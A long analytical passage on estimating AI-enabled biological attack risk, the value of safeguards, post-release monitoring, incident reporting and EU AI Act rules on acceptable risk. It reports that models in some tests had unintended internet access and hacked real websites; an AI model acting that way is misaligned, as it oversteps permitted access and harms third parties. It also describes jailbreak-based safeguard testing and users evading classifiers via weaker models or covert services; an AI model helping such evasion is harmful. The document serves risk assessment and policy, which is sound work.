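For a risk close to broadly acceptable, the disproportion factor would be one or two, and the world's developers would have to spend at most £20 billion to £40 billion a year. For a risk close to unacceptable, the factor would be ten and the maximum about £200 billion a year. If the safeguards stopped only 80% of the added attacks, these amounts would fall by a fifth. Above the unacceptable limit, developers normally couldn't cite cost as a reason to omit safeguards. The estimate of $100 billion is higher than £19.8 billion mainly because Righetti uses an American value of $8.75 million per death.

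Safeguards also block some research, which may lead to deaths. The multiplier of ten makes sense when a company is giving up money for safety. Applying it to lives would let a regulator sacrifice ten patients to save one victim of an attack. Comparing lives one for one is easier to defend. Safeguards that stop 80% of the added attacks would save 9,600 people a year, so they would be worthwhile if the research they blocked would have saved fewer than that.

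That is a small number in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, and if the safeguards slowed research enough to raise the total by one in 6,000, they would cancel their benefit. A filter that blocks only a narrow set of questions about dangerous viruses probably does far less damage, but one that often refused to help ordinary biologists might not. Developers could find out more by measuring how many legitimate requests their filters block and what the blocked users were working on.

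### Which assumption decides the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time. The two rows on laboratory success use results from a trial described below and assume that AI doesn't help people with biology doctorates or make anyone more willing to attack.

| Change to the estimate | Added yearly chance of an epidemic | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 118 | 12,000 |
| Ten times as many people try | 1 in 12 | 120,000 |
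| A tenth as many people try | 1 in 1,180 | 1,200 |
| AI makes laboratory success 2.35 times as likely | 1 in 2,000 | 700 |
| AI makes laboratory success 1.32 times as likely | 1 in 8,600 | 160 |
| Safeguards stop half the added attacks | 1 in 236 | 6,000 |
| Safeguards stop 90% | 1 in 1,180 | 1,200 |
| Safeguards stop 99% | 1 in 11,800 | 120 |

The most troublesome assumption is the number of people who would attempt an attack. Righetti's range for graduates runs from a tenth of the central figure to ten times that figure, so the individual risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 15 in a million. A developer can't narrow that range by testing its model. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they can't observe how many people would become interested if an attack became easier.

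Uplift matters almost as much, and researchers can measure it. If AI made success 1.32 times as likely, instead of 11 times as likely for graduates, the added deaths would fall by a factor of about 75. The two assumptions also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, total deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the graduates' laboratory success is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness to attack is raised to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both are raised.

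None of these changes would satisfy the extended societal line. Only the two rows with a chance below 1 in 5,000 would meet even HSE's limit for 50 deaths.

### The expert survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

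Most of the participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The survey also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the safeguards together would remove about 90% of the added risk. Not all of that reduction can be credited to AI developers, since part of it would come from DNA companies' screening.

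The survey's figures are close to those in the GovAI report, but the two are not independent. Righetti worked on both and used the survey as evidence for several of the model's assumptions.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift with real equipment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the production of a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI models had no safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

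Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through the other tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the central sequence, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35, and about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical single task.

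The AI of mid-2025 was therefore far below the GovAI report's threshold of an extra ten in 100. But the trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers also supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even those who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project by themselves.

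AI helps much more with work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert score. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. Anthropic's two-day planning trial, which also involved no laboratory work, may therefore be weak evidence of how many people could carry out their plans.

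However, practical skill may be a smaller obstacle than the laboratory trial suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials for one task. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could work, and the others had often been given bad advice by the AI. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

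Companies have begun to use smaller trials in their release decisions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, to judge the marginal risk of releasing Beam. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Such a trial might detect a very large effect, but it is poor evidence that the models give no help.

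Experts had expected AI to help more in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was 27% success with AI and 12% without. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would imply a risk of 0.7%.

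### Limits stated as risk

These estimates could help to set limits for AI directly. Koessler and colleagues advised developers to decide how much risk is tolerable before choosing a capability threshold, and the GovAI model can connect the two. For example, if a regulator would tolerate 1,200 added deaths a year, an AI model that helped an extra ten graduates in 100 would need safeguards that stopped 90% of the added attacks.

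Another proposal, from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), is to convert the tiers that developers already use, such as "high", into quantities of expected harm. A developer with a "high" capability model would then have to show that its safeguards reduce the model's risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

A risk tier needs to specify frequency as well as severity. Righetti argues that 12,000 deaths a year would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because thousands of people would die. But that definition covers only severity, and 12,000 is an average over many years, most of which would have no attack. Any epidemic in the model would kill thousands and so meet the definition, whether its yearly chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Britain's National Risk Register avoids this problem by placing each threat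 on a grid of likelihood and impact. On that grid, the more capable AI would move a lone attacker's epidemic into a more worrying category.

Somebody would also have to divide the limit among companies. If governments let AI add one in a million to everyone's yearly risk of death, ten developers might each be allowed 800 expected deaths a year. An eleventh developer would have to take part of the others' shares, or the total would exceed the limit.

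### From a safeguard test to yearly harm

The GovAI estimate describes AI without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could estimate what its safeguards achieve. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long this takes. If the safeguards would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one.

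The next step is to ask how many attackers would put up with the delay. The expected harm is

attempts a year × average chance of success × damage per success.

The developer calculates this without the AI model and again with the protected model. The difference is the harm that the model adds.

Suppose there is one attempt every ten years and a success would kill 100,000 people. Half of the attackers would give up after three months and half after a year. Without AI, their average chance of success is 1%, so the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. An unprotected model raises the chance to 6% and the expected harm to 600 deaths a year. If the model has safeguards that take six months to evade, the first group gives up before getting past them, and the second has only six months left for the project. If the average chance then falls to 2%, the expected harm is 200 deaths a year, so the protected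 model adds 100 deaths a year instead of 500.

The developer would release the model only if the added harm was below a limit set in advance, and would keep testing the safeguards afterwards. Anthropic expected public universal jailbreaks to be available on up to one day in five, so a test before release would soon be out of date. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month figure arbitrarily, and the method doesn't suit attacks that need only a few days of help.

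They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Its estimate of total harm depends directly on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. The estimated share of the added harm that the safeguards remove is less sensitive to that number. In the example, it is four-fifths whether there is one attempt in ten years or one in a hundred. This makes the method more useful for choosing between two sets of safeguards than for showing that either is good enough.

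### The case for numbers and against false precision

Supporters of numerical estimates can point out that the forecasters had stated their expectations as percentages, so after the laboratory trial they could see how wrong they were. A developer that calls a risk "very low" can't be corrected in this way. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two experts who argue about whether AI makes bioterrorism likely may find that they agree about laboratory skills and differ only about how many people want to start an epidemic.

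If a figure such as 12,000 is repeated without its range, readers may mistake it for a count. It rests on expert judgement, and the virologists' predictions were far off even for an eight-week experiment in their own field. A company that wants to release a model could also choose low values for the assumptions that nobody can check. Righetti notes that specialists often recommend combining numbers with qualitative analysis when assessing terrorism. HSE is similarly cautious about cost-benefit analysis.

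Both sides could accept decisions that hold across most of the range. Even if AI made laboratory success only 1.32 times as likely, preventing the resulting 160 deaths a year would justify about £260 million in spending on safeguards before any multiplier. The claim that the risk is close to broadly acceptable depends much more on which estimate is used. The reviewers' median implies a little under one added death per million people a year, Righetti's implies 1.5, and the top of the range is nearly 40.

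## AI models after release

Tests before release cannot show how many people will try to misuse a model, but after release a developer can at least look for them. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can record every request and withdraw the model within a day. DePuy had no such record of its hip implants and could not withdraw them remotely. In 2026 a fault at Anthropic showed how much a developer's records can miss, and an order from the US government showed how quickly a model can be withdrawn. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer record every request or withdraw the model.

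### Eleven months without a filter

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers, which block requests for help with weapons, had not been running for a large group of contractors. The contractors worked for outside vendors and gave feedback on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 contractors generated roughly 133 million exchanges between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, and April 2026.

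A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording which requests looked dangerous, so no alert reached anyone who might have noticed the fault. A cybersecurity writer calls this "not a minor incident regardless of outcome" in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the model's defences. In February it had described a life sciences company with up to 10,000 approved exemptions from the classifiers. The fault gave unfiltered access to five times as many people, with weaker vetting. If one person in 20,000 wanted to cause harm, which is the invented rate used earlier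 for exempt users, a group of 50,000 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one such person.

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent through the platforms. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have served good or bad purposes. They also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

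No hip manufacturer could replay eleven months of operations in this way. But the search was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, because a contractor hired to ask dangerous questions could have asked some for private reasons without standing out. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts contained real misuse and staff drew their 30 at random from that group, they would have had about a 66% chance of picking none of the five. Sonnet 5 may also have overlooked some dangerous conversations, which no person would then have read. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning depends on its untested assumption that an attacker would need help over several weeks.

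### Correcting the February verdict

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the classifiers were still off for the contractors. The company rated the biological risk from its models "very low", largely because of those classifiers. It now says that the risk in February was "low" and that it had not considered its feedback platforms as a source of risk. A device manufacturer makes the same mistake when it leaves a hazard out of its ISO 14971 analysis.

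The correction was right even though Anthropic found no sign that anyone had been harmed, because risk concerns what could have happened, and 50,000 people had access that the February assessment assumed they lacked. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". However, outsiders can't tell how large the correction was without numbers behind the two labels.

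Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms only when an outsider reported it in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the report, but the access had been open for several weeks.

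Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing a great deal that it did not have to, but doubts that the company would notice a serious problem in time. In some of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended internet access, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

Outsiders have few ways to check such disclosures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an independent review of the August report but did not. The research organisation METR reviewed one section, on models acting against their developer's wishes, but not the biology section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's own report and that the company could have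 vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained in September that Anthropic had refused to release logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as two forms of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 was open only to invited users.

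Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred the models, or gave any foreign person access to them. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm calls the use of export controls on access to an AI model unprecedented.

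The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Mythos 5's invited users had been working on the security of important software, so the withdrawal took a tool away from defenders as well as from possible attackers.

The government did not publish the order, so the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of the reasons for it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the company said that the order cited national security powers and that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks. That concern was plausible, because a jailbreak that removed Fable 5's extra safeguards could have given any member of the public something close to Mythos 5. But it does not fully explain why the order also covered Mythos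 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen.

The decision involved little of the process that preceded the withdrawal of Opana ER, when the FDA presented its data to outside advisers, who voted in public. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other government agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The need to act quickly is a fair reason to skip such a review when a model may be giving attackers dangerous help, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing the evidence afterwards.

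The US Commerce Department ended its export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Accounts differ on what had changed. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards. Bove (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it was unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials.

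The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn almost at once. Anthropic's users lost the models on the day of the order and got Fable 5 back 19 days later. In Australia, by contrast, DePuy went on selling the ASR hip for 27 months after the registry's warning, and patients who already had one could only have it removed by surgery.

However, export controls are a poor way to decide when such a withdrawal is justified. They restrict a technology based on who receives it, but the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the user does with it. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, an American who wanted to build a weapon could have kept access while a Canadian doctor lost it. The government also published no test that the models had to pass before they could return. Other developers therefore can't tell from this case how serious a jailbreak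 must be to trigger a withdrawal, or how well it must be fixed before a model can return.

Withdrawing one company's model may also send attackers to another's. The government seems to have considered this, because it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported. OpenAI restricted the model in response to that request, not to a published rule that applied to every developer.

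### What a developer can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include spying, fraud, surveillance, weapons and other harms. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

A developer that keeps conversations can see what a user asked for, how much the model helped, and sometimes who the user was. In one case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu viruses that might spread among mammals. The researcher used only weaker models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic read the messages and judged that Claude had helped mostly with data analysis and planning, and that stronger models would have helped much more. The messages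 are evidence about a real project, which a trial with volunteers can't provide, but they don't show whether the experiments went ahead or succeeded.

The bird flu project was one of five biology cases, and the others concerned two viruses and several kinds of toxin. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim they meant any harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people recognise a coming pandemic or design a vaccine, and some toxins are the basis of medicines. But the same knowledge could help somebody make a weapon. Researchers may not know the purpose of their work. In the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

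Anthropic could close the accounts without deciding what the researchers intended. Several of them were in countries where it does not offer Claude, and in the toxin cases it banned them for that reason. The rule is easy to apply, but like the export order it depends on where people are or come from, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken it. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to target known weapons of mass harm and leave room for medical research, so they had let most of the work in the toxin cases through.

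Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot allow all the beneficial work in such fields while stopping all the harmful work. It wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. These checks would help with impostors, but much less with a qualified scientist at a genuine institution whose government has a hidden purpose, a possibility the Soviet example raises.

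Bans were often short-lived. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and it warned governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The service also used a competitor's model for some requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's safeguards changed where the researchers got help but didn't necessarily stop them from getting it.

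### What stays out of sight

Anthropic has agreed not to keep some customers' conversations. Users of the covert service continued to reach Claude through companies with such agreements, which limited what investigators could see. In a separate case, criminals stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer watching that account might have seen only an increase in use by an established customer.

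Anthropic now plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company says it has caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests that each seemed harmless. Thirty days is long enough to connect the stages of a fast cyberattack, but short compared with the months Anthropic thinks it would take to develop a biological weapon. If Anthropic had deleted the contractors' conversations after 30 days, its search in the spring of 2026 would have covered about one of the eleven months. Keeping data for longer would make such searches more useful but would also expose more private conversations if someone broke in.

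A developer may record how a model is used but review only some of the records. Anthropic checks some kinds of internal use only by sampling, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a rate of 0.2% for one of them. If the sampling is random and an incident involves 100 requests, the sample has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. At the 25% rate that Anthropic uses for some riskier activity, the sample would almost certainly include several.

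A developer also cannot see what happens outside its service. It may know that a user asked for help with a virus without knowing whether anyone grew it, and it may never hear about a victim. It cannot count the people whose attempts it failed to notice. Suppose a developer finds five serious cases in a year. If it detects half of all such cases, there were ten, and if it detects one in 20, there were 100. A rise from five to ten the next year could mean that misuse had doubled or that detection had improved.

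The hip registry avoided this problem because it recorded nearly every operation and failure, so a failure rate could be calculated. Anthropic's case studies don't provide a comparable rate. In one 30-day period, Anthropic examined activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how much suspicious activity is innocent, but only among the users Anthropic had identified.

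Anthropic reported no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The result is encouraging, but when the study period ended in August, Fable 5 had been available only since June, with a 19-day interruption. Misuse could easily go undetected for longer than that.

Because so few attacks are known, some researchers have tried to describe one in advance. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They end with nine falsifiable predictions, which investigators could compare with the facts if an attack occurs.

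### Weights that cannot be recalled

One person in Anthropic's case studies used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped further help but did not affect the finished system, because it ran on AI models installed on local computers.

After someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make them switch to it.

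An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer expects its model to add £500,000 a year to the damage from cyberattacks, but the true figure is £2 million. If it runs the model itself, discovers the error after three months and withdraws the model, the total damage is £500,000. If it has published the weights and attackers use them for five years, the total is

£2 million × 5 = £10 million.

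The same mistake does 20 times as much harm when a developer publishes a model's weights as when it offers the model as a service. The developer therefore needs much stronger evidence before publishing the weights.

OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. It assumed that attackers would alter the models, so testing them with their safeguards on would have revealed little. Its researchers instead trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which was available only as a service, and with open-weight models from other companies.

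The altered versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology they did slightly better than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what was already possible. These findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

Because the release of model weights can't be reversed, it was sensible for OpenAI to test a version it had deliberately made more dangerous. This resembles HSE's use of a credible bad scenario when nobody knows the probability. OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than most attackers, so its attempt was probably stronger than theirs would have been at the time. But attackers can keep the weights for years and combine them with training methods and software that did not exist in 2025, so one test before release can't rule out what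 they will manage later.

Showing that a model is weaker than o3 doesn't show that it is harmless. In virology, o3 had already reached the level that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected to raise the risk of a major epidemic fivefold, though the experts may have been wrong.

OpenAI measured the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing it with other open-weight models. These make a more reliable baseline than hosted models because nobody can withdraw them, so they will remain available to attackers. But every open release permanently raises the baseline for the next, and no regulator can lower it again by acting against the latest company to release a model.

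Open-weight models have since improved a great deal. As of December 2026, the best ones are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. The cybersecurity writer who described Anthropic's classifier gap considers one of them, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5. That is a personal judgement without test results, but even a gap of several months means that an ability Anthropic restricts to invited users may soon be available to anyone. Holding back a hosted model may then give defenders time to prepare, and how much that helps depends on how they use the time.

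### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Until recently, developers could decide whether to tell a government about a serious failure. California has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York will require them from 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines for companies that have signed it.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
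|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

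New York's general reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, while the Code sets different deadlines for different types of harm, as European device law does. An early report lets officials warn other developers or look for victims. But the company knows least at that point, so the Code allows for later, more detailed reports.

A deadline starts only when the developer knows about the problem. Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months before it corrected the fault. Even a 24-hour rule would not have shortened that period, though better monitoring might have.

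The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under California's law, a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, theft of weights that leads to injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Anthropic's classifier gap was probably none of these, because the company found no harm and the fault was in its own software. Anthropic has set out a wider definition that counts theft of weights even if nobody is hurt, but that would not cover a filter switched off by accident either.

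Developers may also work with more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, including those under California's law and the EU Code, while its older Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. If the definitions differ, staff who discover a problem have to check it against each one before they know whom to tell.

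A rule could require developers to report any serious failure of a safeguard, whether or not they find evidence of harm. Under such a rule, officials would have learned about the contractors in the spring of 2026, and other companies could have checked their own systems months before Anthropic's public report in August. The rule would need a threshold, such as the number of people affected or the length of the failure, so that regulators don't receive a report of every brief filter outage. The contractor failure, which affected fifty thousand people and lasted eleven months, would exceed any reasonable threshold.

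## European Union rules on acceptable AI risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two separate sets of rules for deciding whether an AI system's risks are acceptable. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Another part of the Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, like those behind Claude and ChatGPT, and their developers can comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under both sets of rules, the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

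### Which rules apply, and when

The high-risk category covers AI in fields such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't fall into this category merely because someone could use it to plan an attack. The Code therefore matters more than Article 9 for the misuse of frontier models.

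Article 9 was due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it. The National Law Review identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The table's dates for high-risk systems come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and its dates for general-purpose models come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

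| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 9, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### "Judged to be acceptable"

The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a developer to manage risks so that what remains of each risk, and of all of them together, "is judged to be acceptable". The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add protective measures against the risks it can't eliminate, and give information and sometimes training to the organisations that will use the system.

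Most of these rules come from product safety law. ISO 14971 has the same order of measures and the same two judgements, one on each risk and one on the total risk. Like a device manufacturer, an AI company must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and revise its assessment using evidence gathered after sale. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, note that the Act's first draft closely followed the medical device regulation but omitted its reference to the balance of benefits and risks. The final text also omits this reference.

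Suppose a company sells software that sorts patients in an emergency department and wrongly sends one urgent patient in 500 to the back of the queue. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the company to test the software against "probabilistic thresholds" it set beforehand. The software would pass if the limit were one in 200 but fail if it were one in 1,000. The Article doesn't give a limit, name the person who must judge the risk acceptable, or mention the patients whom faster sorting would help. Teichmann adds in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which are harder to measure than deaths.

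Another sentence limits the whole Article to risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce or eliminate through design or technical information. This spares companies from having to solve problems outside their control. But read literally, it also exempts a severe risk from the test of acceptability if no design could reduce it. Under HSE's scheme, such a risk could be a reason to forbid the activity.

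### The argument over "reasonable"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Commission had already interpreted that phrase in medical device law to mean that cost could not be considered. The European Parliament proposed softer wording in 2023, and the final text combined elements of both.

| Text | The remaining risk must be | Developers must reduce risks |
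|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "judged acceptable" | "as far as possible" |
| Parliament, 2023 | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "as far as technically feasible", involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant |
| Final Act, 2024 | "judged to be acceptable" | "in as far as technically feasible" |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, like the device certifiers, called the Commission's version unworkable because it gave companies no point at which to stop reducing risk. They expected companies to stop at the "state of the art" instead, a term so vague that it might mean whatever the industry currently does. Google had announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If large companies' practices define the state of the art, a commercial decision like that could lower the standard for everyone.

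They also thought that a ban on considering cost would encourage companies to hide that they had considered it. After the Commission required device manufacturers to follow its interpretation, some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness like the one in negligence law. It weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of a precaution and the usefulness lost by taking it. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour, for example, would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. They acknowledged that companies have an interest in settling every uncertainty in their own favour, so they proposed weighting the test towards safety, having regulators issue guidance, and consulting the people affected. They suggested ALARP as a compromise, partly because its disproportion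 factor can rise with the danger, which suits a technology with a small chance of very severe harm.

Negotiators dropped Parliament's word "reasonably" and the reference to outside stakeholders. Even so, Teichmann, writing in the same journal in 2026, interprets the final Article 9 as a form of ALARP, including the gross disproportion test. In support, Teichmann cites a paper on investment risk, not a court decision or the wording of the Act.

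Under ALARP, the company in the invented drug pump example could leave out the £20 million sensor, but a literal reading of Article 9 would require it because it was technically feasible. The literal reading seems stronger on the acceptance test, because the lawmakers had the word "reasonably" in front of them and left it out. Nearby paragraphs give some support to Teichmann's reading, since they call for "appropriate and targeted" measures and "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out. No court can settle the matter until the Article applies.

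A technical standard could settle part of it sooner. Companies that follow an approved European standard can use it to show that they comply, and the Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. Their risk management standard was still a draft in late 2025. Existing international standards are a poor substitute for governing frontier models because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they mainly address AI built for narrow tasks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's more basic worry was that standards bodies consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of fundamental rights. How many wrongly triaged patients a hospital should accept is a political question, even though an engineer can specify how to measure a triage program's error rate.

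### How the Code reaches a decision

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller procedure than Article 9. It covers "systemic" risks, which arise from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. Developers must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

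For each of these, the developer first defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. They may also include estimates of risk. The developer explains which safeguards are needed at each tier and why its criteria would keep the risk acceptable.

The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It adds a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable, the developer may proceed. If not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The same rule applies when the developer continues to develop a model or uses it inside the company.

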